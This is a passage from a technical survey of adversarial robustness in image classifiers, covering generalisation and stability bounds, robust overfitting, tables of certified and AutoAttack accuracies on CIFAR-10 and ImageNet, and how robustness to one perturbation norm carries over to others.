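Generalisation bounds limit the difference between a model's loss on training data and on new data. The limit is proportional to the model's flexibility divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the robust loss contains the term ε‖w‖₁, which adds flexibility. If the only limit on the weights is ‖w‖₂ ≤ R, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as R√d, where d is the number of features. This adds a term of order εR√(d/n) to the bound. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2019) proves that this term is unavoidable when flexibility is measured by Rademacher complexity. Limiting ‖w‖₁ directly removes the √d. Similar bounds for deep networks are usually too loose to be informative.

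*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the extra data can be necessary for any learning algorithm. In its main example, each class has a normal distribution. Suppose each of 10,000 features equals the label y plus independent noise with standard deviation 5, and the learner's weight vector is the average of yx over the training examples.

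With a single training example, this classifier is right on more than 99.9% of clean inputs. The noise in the weights is five times as large as the signal, but it mostly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 features. It doesn't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which sums the absolute values of the weights, so an adversary with ε = 0.25 reduces accuracy to about 50%. With ten training examples, the classifier is almost always right even under attack. Schmidt and colleagues prove that in such problems the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as √d, while one example can be enough for clean accuracy.

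#### Stability

Another way to bound the generalisation gap is to compare two training runs whose data differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights, small gradient steps on a shared example never increase the distance between the two runs' weights. Only steps on the differing example can, and with n training examples these make up about one step in n. If gradients have length at most G, the expected difference in loss after T steps with learning rate η is at most 2ηTG²/n.

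The robust loss isn't smooth, because the worst perturbation can jump when the weights change slightly. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, show that such a jump changes the gradient by at most 2Mε, where M limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. Every step can then move the runs apart by 2ηMε, and the bound becomes

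ηTG(2G/n + 2Mε)

The second term grows with the radius and the length of training, and more data doesn't reduce it. This suggests that long adversarial training could generalise badly, although an upper bound can't prove that it does. In this form, the analysis also assumes convexity, so it describes deep networks only loosely.

#### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter documented the problem in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their network's error on PGD-attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while its error on attacked training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off.

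They found the same effect on three other image data sets and with ℓ2 perturbations. Early stopping avoided most of the damage, and no standard remedy they tried, such as weight penalties or data augmentation, did significantly better on its own. Early stopping also matched the gains of most newer training methods. On the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard, their network had 53.4% robust accuracy and TRADES had 53.1%, although their network was twice as wide as the TRADES network.

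Certified training can overfit too. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training data raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%.

De Palma tuned some settings on the test images, as researchers had in earlier work on certified training. Each certificate is still valid, but accuracy on new images could be somewhat lower than the test figures.

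### Current robust accuracies

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The leading models in that collection all use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its features. The table lists their AutoAttack results beside the certified results of CC-Dist (De Palma) and LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues).

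| Data set | Perturbations | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 35.1% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.5% | 87.3% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof |
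| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | AutoAttack |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% | Proof |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is 40 points higher than CC-Dist's certified accuracy. Most of this gap comes from restricting the network so that a verifier can handle it, though CC-Dist is also much smaller and trains without extra data. Loose proofs explain little of the gap, because CC-Dist has only 36.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and the verifier certifies nearly every image that the attack fails to break. De Palma notes that networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds do better at this radius and suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally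 limited there.

Robustness also lowers clean accuracy. The leading ℓ∞ models are 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points below it on ImageNet. Part of that difference comes from architecture. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker models.

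### Perturbations outside the training set's ball

Even a perfect certificate guarantees nothing about perturbations outside its ball, and a ball in one norm covers very little of a useful ball in another. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so a certificate at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to about 0.03. An ℓ2 ball of radius r contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 numbers, so a certificate at ℓ2 radius 36/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

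Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against one norm each, then attacked every network in all three norms to measure how well robustness to one norm carries over to the others in practice. The last row shows their method, which trains against all three norms together.

| Training perturbations | ℓ∞ attacks, 0.03 | ℓ2 attacks, 0.5 | ℓ1 attacks, 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
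| ℓ2 | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training against ℓ∞ perturbations protected well against ℓ2 attacks of this size but poorly against ℓ1 attacks, which can change a few pixels completely. On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 90.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 10. Its first layer, like that of Mądry and colleagues' network, relied on brightness thresholds, which don't stop large changes to a few pixels. Thresholds also hide useful gradients, and Maini and colleagues found that networks with more thresholds were more vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that don't use gradients.

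Training against several norms requires knowing in advance which ones matter. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated robustness testing tool, therefore attacks each model in several norms and at several radii, including models trained against only one norm. It also uses FOSC, the measure of PGD convergence described earlier, to flag models whose gradients may be misleading.

Many realistic changes to an image fall outside a small ball in any of these norms. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change most of its pixels by far more than 8/255 while leaving its content obvious. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that small rotations and shifts fool standard image classifiers, and that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives little protection against them.
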